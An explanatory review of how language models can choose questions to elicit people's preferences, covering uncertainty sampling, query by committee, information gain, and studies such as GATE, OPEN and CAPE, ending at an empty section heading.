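# Using uncertainty and disagreement to choose the questions a language model asks about people's preferences

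## Preferences, fixed prompts and active learning

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by interacting with them, so that another person or a computer system can choose on their behalf. Online services have long done this crudely with star ratings. Large language models can elicit more detailed preferences because they can ask questions in ordinary words and use whatever the person writes back. The elicitor is the part of the system that chooses and asks the questions. It may be a language model alone or one combined with other software.

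People will answer only a limited number of questions, and a question whose answer is easy to predict provides almost no information, so the elicitor needs to choose each question carefully. Researchers in active learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing which data to request, have studied a similar problem for decades, mostly to reduce the work of people who label text and images.

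### What a prompt leaves open

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a reader who says they enjoy articles about tennis. The reader may follow the professional tour, or may play at weekends and want help with their serve. A recommender cannot determine which from that statement alone.

Examples also leave the reader's preferences ambiguous. Suppose the reader says they liked a match report, a profile of a champion and a guide to the second serve. They could like anything about tennis, or only serious writing about it. These two hypotheses lead to opposite predictions for a piece of tennis humour, and more match reports would not help distinguish them.

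A longer prompt is the obvious remedy, but to write one the reader has to work out which features of an article matter to them, how to trade one against another, and what they would want in odd cases they haven't seen. A model can fill some of the gaps by guessing. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested how well models do this, using 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and automated checks on whether the output met each one. Models often met requirements that the prompt left out, but they did so inconsistently, and their performance on these requirements was more likely to get worse when the model was updated. Putting every requirement into one prompt also made performance worse, because the models had trouble following long and complex instructions. Newer models may well handle long prompts better, but that would not help a reader who never thought to mention humour. Guessing also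 works badly for personal taste, since there is no single right answer for a model to have learned in training.

### Four ways to collect a specification

A specification is everything the person has supplied about their preferences, whether a prompt, a set of labelled examples or the transcript of a conversation. Li and colleagues classify methods of collecting a specification in two ways. The first is by whether the method is passive, meaning the person supplies everything at once, or interactive, meaning each query can depend on the answers so far. The second is by whether the person supplies labels on examples or free text.

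| | Passive | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Examples** | Supervised learning: the person labels a set of items and a model learns from them | Pool-based active learning: a program picks the next item to label from a fixed collection |
| **Free text** | Prompting: the person writes a description | Generative elicitation: a language model writes the questions and reads the replies |

For the tennis reader, marking three articles is supervised learning and writing a sentence is prompting. In pool-based active learning, a program that is uncertain whether the reader likes humour might pick a satirical article from its collection for the reader to judge. The last cell was empty when Li and colleagues drew up the scheme, and they named the methods that fill it generative active task elicitation. With these methods, the model can ask an open question, such as what the reader likes about tennis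 articles, which the person answers in their own words. It can also ask closed questions, which offer fixed options, such as a yes or no on an article it has just made up.

What would make one of these specifications better than another? Li and colleagues want it to predict the person well and to cost the person little, which gives an objective to maximise:

agreement(f, g) − λ · C(s)

Here f is the person's own judgement of any item, s is the specification, and g is the model's predictions from s. Agreement is high when the average gap between f and g over many items is small. C(s) is the effort put into the specification, measured for instance in words typed, and λ sets how much extra agreement justifies a unit of effort. Li and colleagues put a separate weight on each term, but only the ratio of the weights affects which method scores best. The whole expression is averaged over people,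 so a method's score reflects both the articulate people it suits and the others it exhausts.

Li and colleagues used this objective to frame the problem but did not optimise it directly. They gave each participant up to five minutes with one method and compared how well the resulting specifications predicted that person's choices. Questions from a language model generally did as well as the alternatives or better. Fixing the time removes the need to choose λ, but a deployed elicitor cannot avoid that choice because it must at some point decide whether another question is worth the effort.

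### Why chosen questions can beat random ones

Suppose a person will read any article up to a certain length and nothing longer, and that this limit is somewhere between zero and 2,000 words. Asking whether they would read a 1,000-word article rules out half the range, whichever answer they give. Each further question about the midpoint of the remaining range halves it again, so ten answers narrow it to about two words.

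If the lengths are chosen at random instead, the first few questions help, but soon most fall outside the range still in doubt, where earlier answers have already settled the reply. After ten random questions the remaining range still averages about 330 words, and narrowing it to two would take some 2,000 questions. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) gives the general result that each midpoint question halves the prediction error, while n random labels leave an error of the order of 1/n. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) uses the same search to show the potential of active learning, but calls it a toy example, with one dimension, two possible labels and no mistaken labels.

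Choosing which examples to label also greatly reduced the number of labels needed on real data, at least in favourable conditions. In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, Lewis and Gale (1994) trained classifiers to recognise newswire headlines on a given subject, such as Burma or the federal budget. Each subject covered fewer than one in 200 of the 319,463 headlines available for training, so a random batch would contain hardly any. Their method, uncertainty sampling, starts from three headlines known to be on the subject and fits a classifier that gives every other headline a probability of belonging. It then requests labels for the four headlines whose probabilities are closest to 0.5, refits the classifier, and repeats. After 249 rounds, the classifier had learned from 999 labels. In most cases, random selection needed at least 100,000 labels to match it, and in some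 cases uncertainty sampling reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of as much as 500.

Lewis and Gale warned against taking the ratio at face value. For six of the ten subjects, 999 chosen labels beat the entire training set, so their training procedure must have made poor use of large samples. Results also varied from run to run, partly because of the luck of the three starting headlines. The rarity of the subjects also explains much of the advantage, since random selection is at its worst when almost nothing belongs to the class. Settles reports a smaller gain on a task with balanced classes, telling posts about baseball from posts about hockey when each made up half the collection. After 30 labels, the learner had reached 81% accuracy with uncertainty sampling and 73% with randomly chosen examples. Most people like more than one article in 200, so the smaller gain is probably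 the better guide to what selection can do for preferences.

### Entropy, committees and information

"Closest to 0.5" is a measure of uncertainty that works for two possible labels. The general measure is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. If the possible answers to a question have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. An answer that is 90% likely to be yes has about 0.47 bits, and a certain answer has none. With two answers entropy peaks at 0.5, so Lewis and Gale's rule and a rule of picking the highest entropy choose the same items. The sum runs over a list of possible answers. Yes or no is such a list; a paragraph about why someone reads tennis articles is not, and this is one reason why the methods that score questions most exactly tend to stick to closed ones.

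High entropy does not always mean there is something to learn. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 1999) describes a program that predicts tosses of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. Once the program has seen enough tosses, it will always predict heads, and more tosses won't lower its 45% error rate. Uncertainty sampling would still keep asking for them, because the entropy of each toss is 0.99 bits, nearly the maximum. It would likewise keep asking about opinion columns if a reader opens or skips them depending on mood. The reader's mood creates answer noise, which is uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the elicitor knew the person's preferences perfectly.

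A committee avoids this difficulty by using several predictors instead of one. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky draw the members at random from all the hypotheses that fit every answer so far, then look for an item that half the members classify one way and half the other. Either answer eliminates about half the remaining hypotheses. With a very large committee, every query yields a full bit of information, as the midpoint question does in the search for a length limit. The method doesn't require calculating the midpoint, which is useful because the set of remaining hypotheses usually has a shape too complicated to measure.

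The original method assumes that answers contain no noise, so one contrary answer eliminates a hypothesis for good. Dagan and Engelson (1995) dropped that assumption in *Committee-Based Sampling for Training Probabilistic Classifiers*. They sampled committee members from a probability distribution over models given the data, in which a contrary answer makes a model less likely without ruling it out. After thousands of tosses of the 55% coin, all the members estimate the chance of heads at about 0.55 and predict heads, so they no longer disagree and the method stops requesting answers. The method substantially reduced the labelling needed to tag English words as nouns, verbs and so on, and Argamon-Engelson and Dagan later found that a committee of just two worked very well.

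Behind both lines of work stands an older idea from statistics. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, starts from what the experimenter believes beforehand, expressed as probabilities over the unknown quantity, and uses Shannon's theory to measure how much an experiment adds. Read "question" for experiment and "this person's preferences" for the unknown quantity, and the result is expected information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce the entropy of the elicitor's belief. (A belief, in this sense, is a set of hypotheses with a probability on each.)

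Lindley had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. An elicitor has to predict choices, and the difference can matter a good deal, as Freund and colleagues show with a problem that has two thresholds. For example, a reader might have one length limit for sport articles and another for science articles. At every step there are two best questions, one about each limit, and each provides exactly one bit of information. A program that always picks the sport question gains one bit each time, but its predictions about science never improve. Query by committee avoids this problem because it screens articles as they arrive from the real stream. Science articles keep arriving, and the program asks about them because the committee still disagrees.

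### Where people depart from the assumptions

Most of this work assumes that labels come from an "oracle". In *Proactive learning*, Donmez and Carbonell (2008) summed up the usual assumptions about it: the oracle is never wrong, always answers, is the only one available, and is indifferent to cost. Pool-based methods also assume a fixed collection of items to ask about. These assumptions fit a person describing their own tastes badly.

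Often there is no pool of existing examples to choose from. Li and colleagues could draw on 160,000 news articles for the recommendation task, but they had no ready pool for their other two tasks, which concerned when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread and what counts as a valid email address. Researchers originally preferred pools because, like Lewis and Gale, they expected any text that a learning algorithm composed to be unreadable. Language models can write readable text, but a program that generates examples this way no longer has a finite list to score, and an invented article may not resemble the ones the reader will later meet.

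People can also be wrong about their own preferences. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) put the same questions about which patient should receive a kidney to the same participants in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. According to the study, training a system on unstable responses can leave it misaligned with the people who gave them. Halving searches are especially vulnerable to wrong answers. If the reader's true limit is 600 words and they carelessly say yes to the 1,000-word article, the search discards everything below 1,000 and settles there, even if all their later answers are accurate. The method also favours borderline cases, where people are most likely to waver.

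A thumbs up takes a second and a thoughtful paragraph takes minutes, so the number of questions is a poor measure of C(s). Settles reports that active learning that ignores differences in labelling time may do no better than random selection. C(s) can also depend on who is answering. In one project he describes, on documenting a rare language, the expert annotator worked more efficiently when the program chose uncertain passages, while the novice did better with passages picked at random.

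## Asking from instructions alone

The simplest elicitor is a language model with a paragraph of instructions. The instructions name the subject and tell the model to ask whatever question would reveal most about the person. After each reply, a program adds the question and answer to a transcript, then sends the model the same instructions and the updated transcript. When time runs out, a model reads the transcript and predicts the person's choices. The program never lists the remaining hypotheses or calculates how much a question would reveal, so it relies on whatever the model learned in training about good questions.

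Li and colleagues tested this procedure in their study of generative active task elicitation, or GATE. For article recommendation, they told GPT-4 to find out which topics a person liked to read about, to prefer breadth to depth, and not to assume that any answer was complete. Each question had to ask about something earlier questions had not covered, avoid jargon and be short enough to answer easily. These rules have roughly the same effect as using a score, since a question about a new topic usually has a less predictable answer. But the program doesn't check whether the model follows them.

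### The GATE experiments

The study had 388 participants, each of whom spent up to five minutes with one method on one task and then judged a set of test items. In the first task, participants described their taste in online articles and said which of 16 newspaper and magazine pieces they would read. In the second, they described when they think it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread and judged 28 scenarios, including one in which the bread had earlier been stolen from the person now thinking of taking it. In the third, they described what a valid email address looks like and judged 54 addresses with unusual characters, lengths and domains. Li and colleagues asked for each person's intuition about email addresses, even though an official standard exists.

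| Method | What the participant did | Articles | Bread | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Wrote a paragraph describing their preferences | 30 people | 30 | 26 |
| Random labels | Judged real articles picked at random | 30 | – | – |
| Pool-based active learning | Judged real articles picked for variety | 31 | – | – |
| Generated examples | Judged articles, scenarios or addresses that GPT-4 made up | 30 | 30 | 20 |
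| Yes/no questions | Answered yes/no questions from GPT-4 | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| Open questions | Answered open questions from GPT-4 | 31 | 31 | 19 |

The pool-based program sorted the articles into 15 clusters of similar text and took one from each cluster in turn. It did not measure uncertainty, so outperforming it does not show that a method would outperform uncertainty sampling.

Participants could type any reply, even in the condition that limited GPT-4 to yes/no questions. One person, asked whether it is ethical to steal bread you can afford when the store is closed, said no and added that stealing it would mean damaging the store. Another, asked whether email addresses should allow special characters, accepted the underscore but rejected the plus sign. A program that scores questions over a fixed list of answers would have had to discard these details.

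### Scoring predictions by probability

To predict a person's answers, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the transcript and one test item, and asked for the probability that the person would say yes. Their measure, p(correct), is the probability GPT-4 assigned to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 gives a probability of 0.8 for yes, then p(correct) is 0.8 when the person says yes and 0.2 when they say no. Li and colleagues preferred this to plain accuracy because, in pilot runs, GPT-4 tended to give the same yes-or-no answer for every item in a test set.

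They also wanted to reward methods that learn quickly, so they calculated p(correct) from the transcript as it stood after each minute, subtracted its value before any interaction, and took the area under the resulting curve. Suppose two methods each raise p(correct) by 0.10 over five minutes. The area is 0.45 for a method that reaches that gain by the end of the first minute and stays level, and 0.25 for one that climbs steadily for all five minutes.

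The p(correct) metric rewards overconfidence. Suppose the evidence in a transcript justifies a 70% chance that a reader will like an article. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected p(correct) of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while reporting 1 gives 0.70. A method can therefore score better just because its transcripts make the predictor more confident.

Li and colleagues also ran an analysis less exposed to this problem, using the AUROC, which is the chance that an item the person accepted gets a higher probability than one they rejected. Making every prediction more extreme does not change that ordering. The overall pattern held, but the gains were smaller, particularly for open questions, and varied more from person to person, so fewer differences were significant. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did not keep its probabilities consistent from one item to the next. Overconfidence would produce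 the same pattern, so more extreme predictions may explain part of the lead that open questions had on p(correct).

### Where questions beat prompts

All three kinds of question gave better predictions than no interaction on every task. The improvements were significant for articles and bread, but on the email task only the improvement from generated examples was significant.

Open questions did best on the article task, where they significantly outperformed written prompts, random labels and pool-based active learning. On the bread task they only matched written prompts. With about 30 people per method, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Li and colleagues say they could not afford a larger sample.

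On the email task, open questions also did significantly better than written prompts, but the prompts were a weak baseline. GPT-4 predicted people's judgements slightly worse with the prompts than with no information about those people. That difference could be noise, but some participants wrote rules they did not follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted user@domain.edu, so a model that applied the written rule would have got that item wrong.

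The email result also depended on which model made the predictions. When Li and colleagues gave the same transcripts to GPT-4o, a later model, open questions still significantly outperformed every baseline on articles but fell behind on email. They attributed this to GPT-4o being more easily misled by noisy answers. In their example, a participant said that an address need not have a dot after the @ sign, then accepted an address that had one. GPT-4o predicted that the participant would reject it, while GPT-4 correctly predicted acceptance. A person who doesn't require a dot can still allow one, so GPT-4o seems to have misread a clear answer.

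Some of the GATE methods' advantage came from speed. They still generally led when judged only on p(correct) at the end of the five minutes, but fewer of the differences were significant. Li and colleagues conclude that questioning gets good results sooner but that the gains then level off, after which further questions may not be worth the person's time.

In the published version, from 2025, Li and colleagues emphasize open questions most. In the 2023 preprint, which reports the same number of participants, they emphasized yes/no questions because these improved on written prompts in every setting. They could not show that the improvement on the bread task was significant. Across all three kinds of question, GATE beat written prompts in six or seven of ten comparisons, depending on the measure. The study is therefore decent evidence that asking beats prompting for article recommendation,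 but weak evidence that open questions beat yes/no ones.

The entropy of participants' answers averaged 0.77 bits across the test items, so people disagreed a good deal and there was room for questions to help. That figure also implies that always guessing the most common answer would have been right between 62% and 78% of the time. Li and colleagues instead compared their methods with GPT-4's uninformed guess, which is an easier baseline to beat if GPT-4 does not know what most people would say. All the participants were English speakers from the United States, and Li and colleagues describe the bread task as too simple to capture the nuances of people's moral preferences.

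### Effort, coverage and trust

Participants rated how mentally demanding their task was on a scale from 1 to 7. They generally found answering questions no harder than writing a prompt, and often easier. Judging examples and answering yes/no questions took the least effort. Open questions had a smaller advantage over writing a prompt, as one would expect when the person has to compose each reply.

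People who wrote prompts also overestimated how much they had covered. On the article task, they rated their prompt's coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test items and 3.9 afterwards. On the bread task, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. This supports the main argument for asking questions, which is that people cannot easily think of everything that matters to them. Participants also said that GPT-4's questions raised points they had not considered, more so for bread and email than for articles.

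Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated an AI interview as more engaging than a standardised survey, and a large majority said it captured their individual views much better. This preference for the AI interview was strongest among those who chose to speak rather than type. These ratings matter because people who enjoy an interview will probably answer more questions. But feeling understood is different from being predicted well, as the email writer's rule illustrates.

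Questions might also change the preferences they are meant to discover. To check, Li and colleagues compared the share of people who said yes to each test item after talking to GPT-4 with the share who said yes after writing a prompt. The shares were close, so the researchers concluded that the questions had not shifted people's preferences. But the check covers only averages, so it could miss changes that cancel out, such as a question about satire making some readers keener on it and putting others off. Both groups had also just spent time thinking about the subject, so comparing them would miss any change caused by that thinking alone.

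Answering questions can also make people less careful with what comes next. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as finding a flat or buying a smart lock. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions, each with two options, about matters the request had left open, such as whether they would install the lock themselves or have someone do it. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a requirement stated in the request, such as installation within a week.

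People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to miss an error when it concerned a part of the decision they had been asked about. Li and colleagues had warned of this kind of over-reliance but had not tested for it. Zheng and colleagues chose the questions in advance from candidates written by GPT-5, so their experiment does not show what would happen if a model chose its questions during the conversation. Their results are still a reason not to judge an elicitor by whether people accept its recommendations. The GATE design avoids this problem because participants judged the test items without seeing the model's predictions.

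### Drift and the choice of examples

Before settling on three kinds of question, Li and colleagues let people converse freely with the model. The model sometimes repeated itself, became incoherent, or followed up on the latest reply and lost track of the task. Restricting it to one type of question kept these problems mostly under control.

The restriction did not work as well for every model. Li and colleagues tried Mixtral, an open-weight model, on the article task. It performed about as well as GPT-4 overall but tended to keep asking about the first interest a person mentioned. One participant said they loved post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral asked about articles on societal collapse, then disaster planning, then food storage and water purification. It was still on the theme more than ten turns later. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether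 they had read about how running builds resilience for emergencies.

Mixtral had the same instructions as GPT-4, including the one to aim for breadth. The participant mostly answered no in one form or another, and each no was easier to predict than the last. Estimating the entropy of the next answer would have given the elicitor a reason to change the subject, whereas an elicitor that works from instructions alone does so only if the model happens to.

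Li and colleagues found no benefit from using uncertainty in their one comparison of selection rules, although that argument suggests adding a measure of it. They tried three ways of picking real articles for a person to judge: at random, by the model's uncertainty about the answer, and for variety. The three did not differ significantly in exploratory tests, which agreed with earlier research on choosing examples for a model's prompt. Li and colleagues therefore used the variety rule as their active learning baseline.

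The comparison was a weak test of uncertainty sampling. To save money, Li and colleagues first cut the pool to a few hundred varied articles, and all three rules chose from that reduced pool, so even the random picks were fairly diverse. They could not get the probabilities needed to calculate entropy from GPT-4, so they took them from GPT-3, an older and smaller model. The articles GPT-3 was most uncertain about may not have been the most useful ones for GPT-4 to ask about. Each run lasted at most five turns. The answers came from simulated users, language models told to play a person with a given background, which are an uncertain substitute for real people. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) found that GPT-4o did not accurately reproduce the behaviour of 30 real people.

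The tests also covered only which existing article to show, not which question to ask. There are far more possible questions than articles, and a bad question, like Mixtral's tenth, about the apocalypse, can waste more of the person's time. In the preprint, Li and colleagues suggested that future work combine uncertainty sampling and disagreement sampling with questions that a model writes freely. Other researchers have since tried this. *BED-LLM* (2025) used simulated users with different tastes in film and found that scoring questions by information gain led to better recommendations than instructions alone.

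### Interviews with newer models

Li and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Current models are far more capable and may well ask better questions and drift less. Three studies from 2026 tested newer models with real people, but none repeated the GATE comparison between questions and written prompts.

The largest study is a preregistered experiment on windows and doors. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, randomly assigned homeowners to an interview with GPT-5.1 (139 people) or to fixed open questions on the same topics (154 people). Both groups answered aloud. GPT-5.1 could follow up on what people said, and the people it interviewed talked for almost twice as long, 8.1 minutes against 4.3. They also covered more of the planned themes. When describing how they chose their windows, for instance, they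 mentioned an average of 7.3 of the nine themes, against 5.9 with fixed questions.

The extra material did not improve predictions. Deng and colleagues gave each transcript, along with background data on the person, to a Gemini model that predicted how the person would rate advertisements they had not discussed. Accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 the largest possible error, was 0.743 after the adaptive interviews and 0.742 after the fixed questions. With only demographic data, it was about 0.73. Predictions were better when the person's reasons for a rating could be traced to something in the interview. Knowing how the person had rated one similar advertisement also helped.

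Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) got a slightly more favourable result with photographs. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 interview 30 people about their taste in images, and used the interviews to help predict each person's ratings on a five-point scale. The average error was 0.549, compared with 0.561 for a neural network that looked only at the images. Both systems had also learned from 255 of the person's own ratings, which left little for an interview to add. The new system also used a different prediction method, so the interviews can explain only part of the small gain.

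The most discouraging result comes from *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), in which a DeepSeek model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each before they responded to 25 moral dilemmas. The model asked one open question on each of ten psychological topics and followed up on whatever was unclear or revealing. GPT-5 then predicted each person's responses from the full transcript and scored 0.400, compared with 0.392 when it had no information about the person and 0.407 for guessing the most common answer. Among the 26 people who answered both kinds of follow-up, adaptive follow-ups did no better than four fixed ones. The sample is small, but the confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points.

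Su and colleagues then had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, look for the cause of the wrong predictions. In 85% of those it examined, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's choice over the other options. The interviews did contain information about what each person was like in general, since the adaptive follow-ups raised GPT-5's success at guessing people's self-reported personality type from 33% to 54%. But predicting a person's choice in a dilemma required knowing how they would settle a particular conflict.

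In the GATE study, by contrast, GPT-4 asked people about stealing bread and then predicted their judgements about stealing bread. Even a few minutes of questions improved its predictions. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models, participants and test items. Still, together with Deng and colleagues' finding about similar advertisements, it suggests that how closely the questions match the choices to be predicted matters more than the interview's length or richness.

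## Representing what is still unknown about the person

A language model that chooses questions from instructions alone has a transcript of what the person has said, but no record of which descriptions of the person's preferences are still plausible. A program needs such a record to choose questions by uncertainty. It usually keeps a probability distribution over hypotheses about the person, which it updates after every answer. The form of these hypotheses matters because no answer can raise the probability of a preference that none of them can express.

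Researchers have mainly represented what is still unknown about a person using numerical weights on named features, profiles written in ordinary language, or a model's predictions of answers the person has not yet given.

### Weights on named features

The traditional form describes an item by its features and a person by how much they care about each one. An article's appeal is the sum of the weights of the features it has. If U(a) and U(b) are the sums for two articles, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the person picks a over b:

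P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(a) − U(b)))

The probability is 0.5 when the sums are equal and 0.88 when article a's sum is higher by 2. The probability never reaches 1, so one careless answer cannot eliminate a hypothesis.

Suppose the elicitor asks whether a reader would prefer a humorous or a political article about tennis. Both options are about tennis, so the weight on tennis cancels out. One hypothesis gives humour a weight of 1.5 and politics −0.5, and so predicts that the reader will pick the humorous article with probability 0.88. A second gives humour −0.5 and politics 0.5, and predicts the same choice with probability 0.27. If the reader picks the humorous article, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability it gave that answer, then rescales the results to sum to one. If both hypotheses started at 0.5, the first rises to 0.77 and the second falls to 0.23.

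It is not obvious which features to use for news articles. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 choose them. Their system, OPEN, gives GPT-4 a short description of the task. GPT-4 then names ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. A Bayesian program draws many random sets of weights for these features. Each set, called a persona, is one hypothesis about the person's preferences. Every weight is drawn from a distribution centred on zero, with the widest spread for the features GPT-4 ranked highest, because people probably differ most on those.

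Each question compares two options with two features apiece. There are 45 possible options and 990 possible comparisons, so the program can score them all and choose the one with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 turns this comparison into an ordinary question, with an invented article to illustrate each option. After the person chooses, the program reweights the personas by Bayes' rule, fits a bell-shaped distribution to them, and draws a new set from it. Without new draws, one persona would soon have nearly all the probability. But a bell curve has only one peak, so if the answers suggest that a reader either plays tennis or follows the professional tour, many of the new personas will fall between the two, where there may be few real readers.

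Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with about 40 people per condition. As in the GATE study, participants spent five minutes answering questions. They then chose between two *New York Times* articles in each of 15 pairs, and methods scored higher the more they improved prediction and the sooner they did so. The complete system came out best. The conditions also separate its parts:

- Given the same answers to OPEN's questions, the Bayesian program predicted choices better than GPT-4 did from the transcript.
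- When the Bayesian program made the predictions, OPEN's comparisons worked better than comparisons GPT-4 chose for itself.
- People did significantly worse when they had to interpret the bare feature lists without GPT-4's wording.
- When GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open questions far outperformed comparisons of either kind.

The last result suggests that open questions drew out more than OPEN's questions did, but OPEN's Bayesian program could not use free-text answers. Its better predictions more than made up for its less informative questions. The study covered only one task with small groups, so the ranking is tentative.

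Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features themselves. Those rankings gave worse predictions than the weights OPEN had learned. People may know that they care more about science than celebrity news but be unable to say how much more, and their choice between two real articles often depends on that difference.

### Learning from earlier people

OPEN starts with almost no information about each new person. Its initial weights are independent, so before the person answers any questions, it treats a taste for science as unrelated to a taste for politics. Real preferences tend to be correlated. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAPE, a system for "cold starts", where there is no history for the current person. CAPE learns these correlations from the complete profiles of earlier users.

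CAPE personalises answers to medical, mathematical and common-sense questions. For each task, it can ask about any of 15 criteria, such as humour or formal definitions, and a user typically cares about two to four of them. The user rates a criterion from 1 to 5 or says they have no preference. In one example, a user strongly rejects a conversational tone, and CAPE then asks about formal definitions, which earlier users who disliked that tone tended to want. If the user welcomes the conversational tone, CAPE asks about humour instead. Either answer also changes the predictions for criteria that CAPE never asks about.

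Bose and colleagues scored the final answers on a scale from 0 (no knowledge of the user's preferences) to 100 (complete knowledge). After five questions, CAPE, which has only about 12,000 parameters, averaged 80.8. A Llama model with eight billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to ask the questions, averaged 68.5.

A more revealing baseline is to ask no questions and use the average preferences of earlier users. This scored about 75.5, better than the trained Llama model on three of the four sets of tasks. CAPE's five questions therefore added only about five points. Most of that gain came from the learned correlations, because without them further questions barely improved on the average. Choosing the questions well contributed less. CAPE closed 24% of the remaining gap with five adaptive questions and 21% with five random ones, a saving of about one question per user.

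All the users were simulated, and they answered more consistently than real people do. The patterns CAPE learned may also be more regular than those in a real population. CAPE uses what similar users wanted to fill in the criteria it did not ask about, so relying on these patterns is riskiest for someone who doesn't fit them.

### Written profiles

Assigning weights to features treats a person's taste as a weighted sum of those features. That sum can't represent a reader who enjoys jokes about politics but not about tennis, unless the model proposed humour about tennis as a feature. A written profile can state the exception directly.

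The elicitor again uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each profile. The tennis reader from earlier has two possible profiles, one in which they like anything about tennis and one in which they like only serious writing about it. The elicitor asks whether they would read a satirical piece about a final. A language model reads each profile and estimates the chance of a yes, say 0.8 for the first and 0.1 for the second. If the profiles started out equally likely and the reader says no, the probability of the first falls to 0.18 and that of the second rises to 0.82.

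Updating each profile takes at least one call to a language model, so systems keep very few. *HyperTrace* (2026), which learns from the responses a user selects, keeps five. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a version with six, each a short list of statements about how someone likes their breakfast. Six equally likely profiles represent only 2.6 bits of uncertainty, so three well-chosen yes/no answers can rule out all but one, which may still be wrong, only less so than the others.

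Both systems therefore rewrite the set as they go. *HyperTrace* revises or replaces its profiles as new evidence arrives, then weights them by how well they predict the user's selection. It also monitors the effective sample size, usually defined as one divided by the sum of the squared weights. If one of five profiles has a weight of 0.9 and the other four have 0.025 each, the effective sample size is only about 1.2. When it falls too low, the program resamples in favour of the better-supported profiles, merges near-duplicates, and fills the empty places with profiles about preferences that the set does not yet cover. In the breakfast system, a model writes six new profiles every turn to explain the conversation so far, and a scorer checks them against it. *BED-LLM* also filters its hypotheses for consistency with past answers.

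When a model rewrites a profile to explain the reader's answers, the new profile will fit those answers well. If the program then raises the profile's weight because it fits, it counts the same evidence twice and can give the profile a higher probability than the answers justify.

### Predictions of answers not yet given

*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) treats uncertainty about a person as uncertainty about the answers the program has not seen, without using explicit hypotheses. This works because a program that could predict a person's answer to every question it might ask would have nothing left to learn about them.

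Their method starts with sequences of questions and answers from many earlier people. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict each answer from the ones before it, shuffling the order so that the model would not depend on it. When a new person answers a question, the program adds the answer to the transcript, and the model gives new probabilities for all the unanswered questions. To judge a possible question, the program simulates answers to it, adds each in turn to the transcript, and measures how far the entropy of the target answers would fall.

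Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance that a reader will open a satirical column, which is one bit of uncertainty. Suppose also that a yes to some other question would raise that chance to 90% and a no would lower it to 10%. Either answer would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so asking the question would remove 0.53 bits. The program can calculate this without a written account of what satire means to this reader.

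Wang and colleagues tested the method on political opinion polls, pupils' answers to maths questions, and the game Twenty Questions. In each trial, the program chose which of 20 questions to ask, then predicted the answers to five others. It predicted better than an untrained Llama model given random questions, and better than a trained model that picked questions similar to those five.

With the same trained model, choosing questions by information gain also beat choosing them at random, but mostly for unusual answers. For answers that fewer than 30% of people gave, the relative gain in accuracy was about five times the overall gain on the polls and more than ten times on the other two datasets. The program can already guess common answers from the population, so careful questions matter most for people whose answers are hard to predict from everyone else's.

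This approach needs a large store of earlier answers, and Wang and colleagues used only questions with fixed options. It also gives the person no profile or weights to inspect, so they cannot easily correct a mistaken prediction that they dislike humour.

### Forming a committee

A program can also form a committee from a belief by drawing several personas or profiles from it as members. Some other ways of forming a committee produce disagreement that reveals little about the person.

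| Members | What differs between them | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or profiles drawn from a belief | The account of this person | The person's answers so far leave the choice open |
| One model under different prompts | The wording of the instructions or the order of the options | The model's estimate depends on the wording |
| Different models | Training data and methods | The answers are open to interpretation, or at least one model has misread them |
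| An ensemble of reward models | Usually the random settings used in training | The item is unlike those the models learned from |

Reward models are trained on many people's comparisons to score responses, so their disagreement is usually about what people in general would prefer. If an ensemble of them disagrees about an unusual article, more ratings from anybody may help, but resolving a disagreement between profiles takes an answer from this reader.

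The members of an ensemble also need to make different errors. For each task and model size, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models, fine-tuning five from each of five pretraining runs. In pretraining, a model learns from general text, and fine-tuning then adapts it to the ratings. The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data but diverged on new kinds of output. Models from the same pretraining run diverged less and tended to overrate the same responses. Ensembles that combined different pretraining runs worked better, but all their members still shared some errors, such as scoring overlong summaries too highly.

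### Agreement on a wrong answer

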